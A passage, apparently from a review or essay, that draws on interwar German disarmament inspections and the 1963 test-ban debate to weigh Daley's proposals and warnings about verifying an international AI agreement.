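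The German record hardly tests this warning, because Allied monitoring got worse over time. In 1932 the German defense ministry made its officer lists secret, which may be a small example of a government restricting information that foreigners found useful, but the ministry had violations to hide. Nuclear inspectors have reduced the problem with simple precautions, such as escorts for visitors and covers over parts of missiles. Daley wants an AI agreement to let the inspected country verify what inspectors collected and kept, though he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

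Finally, he warns that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgment. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology. American opponents of a ban also stressed that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity. The technique was real, but they made the assumptions most favorable to the cheater about how easy it would be to use.

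The German record supports Daley on this point, although the pressure was in the opposite direction. He worries that opponents will keep raising the standard until no agreement can meet it. In the 1920s, Britain and France lowered the standard to protect an agreement they already had. They had the same inspectors' reports but disagreed about how much disarmament was enough, and in December 1926 they announced the end of inspections although no inspector had told them that Germany was complying.
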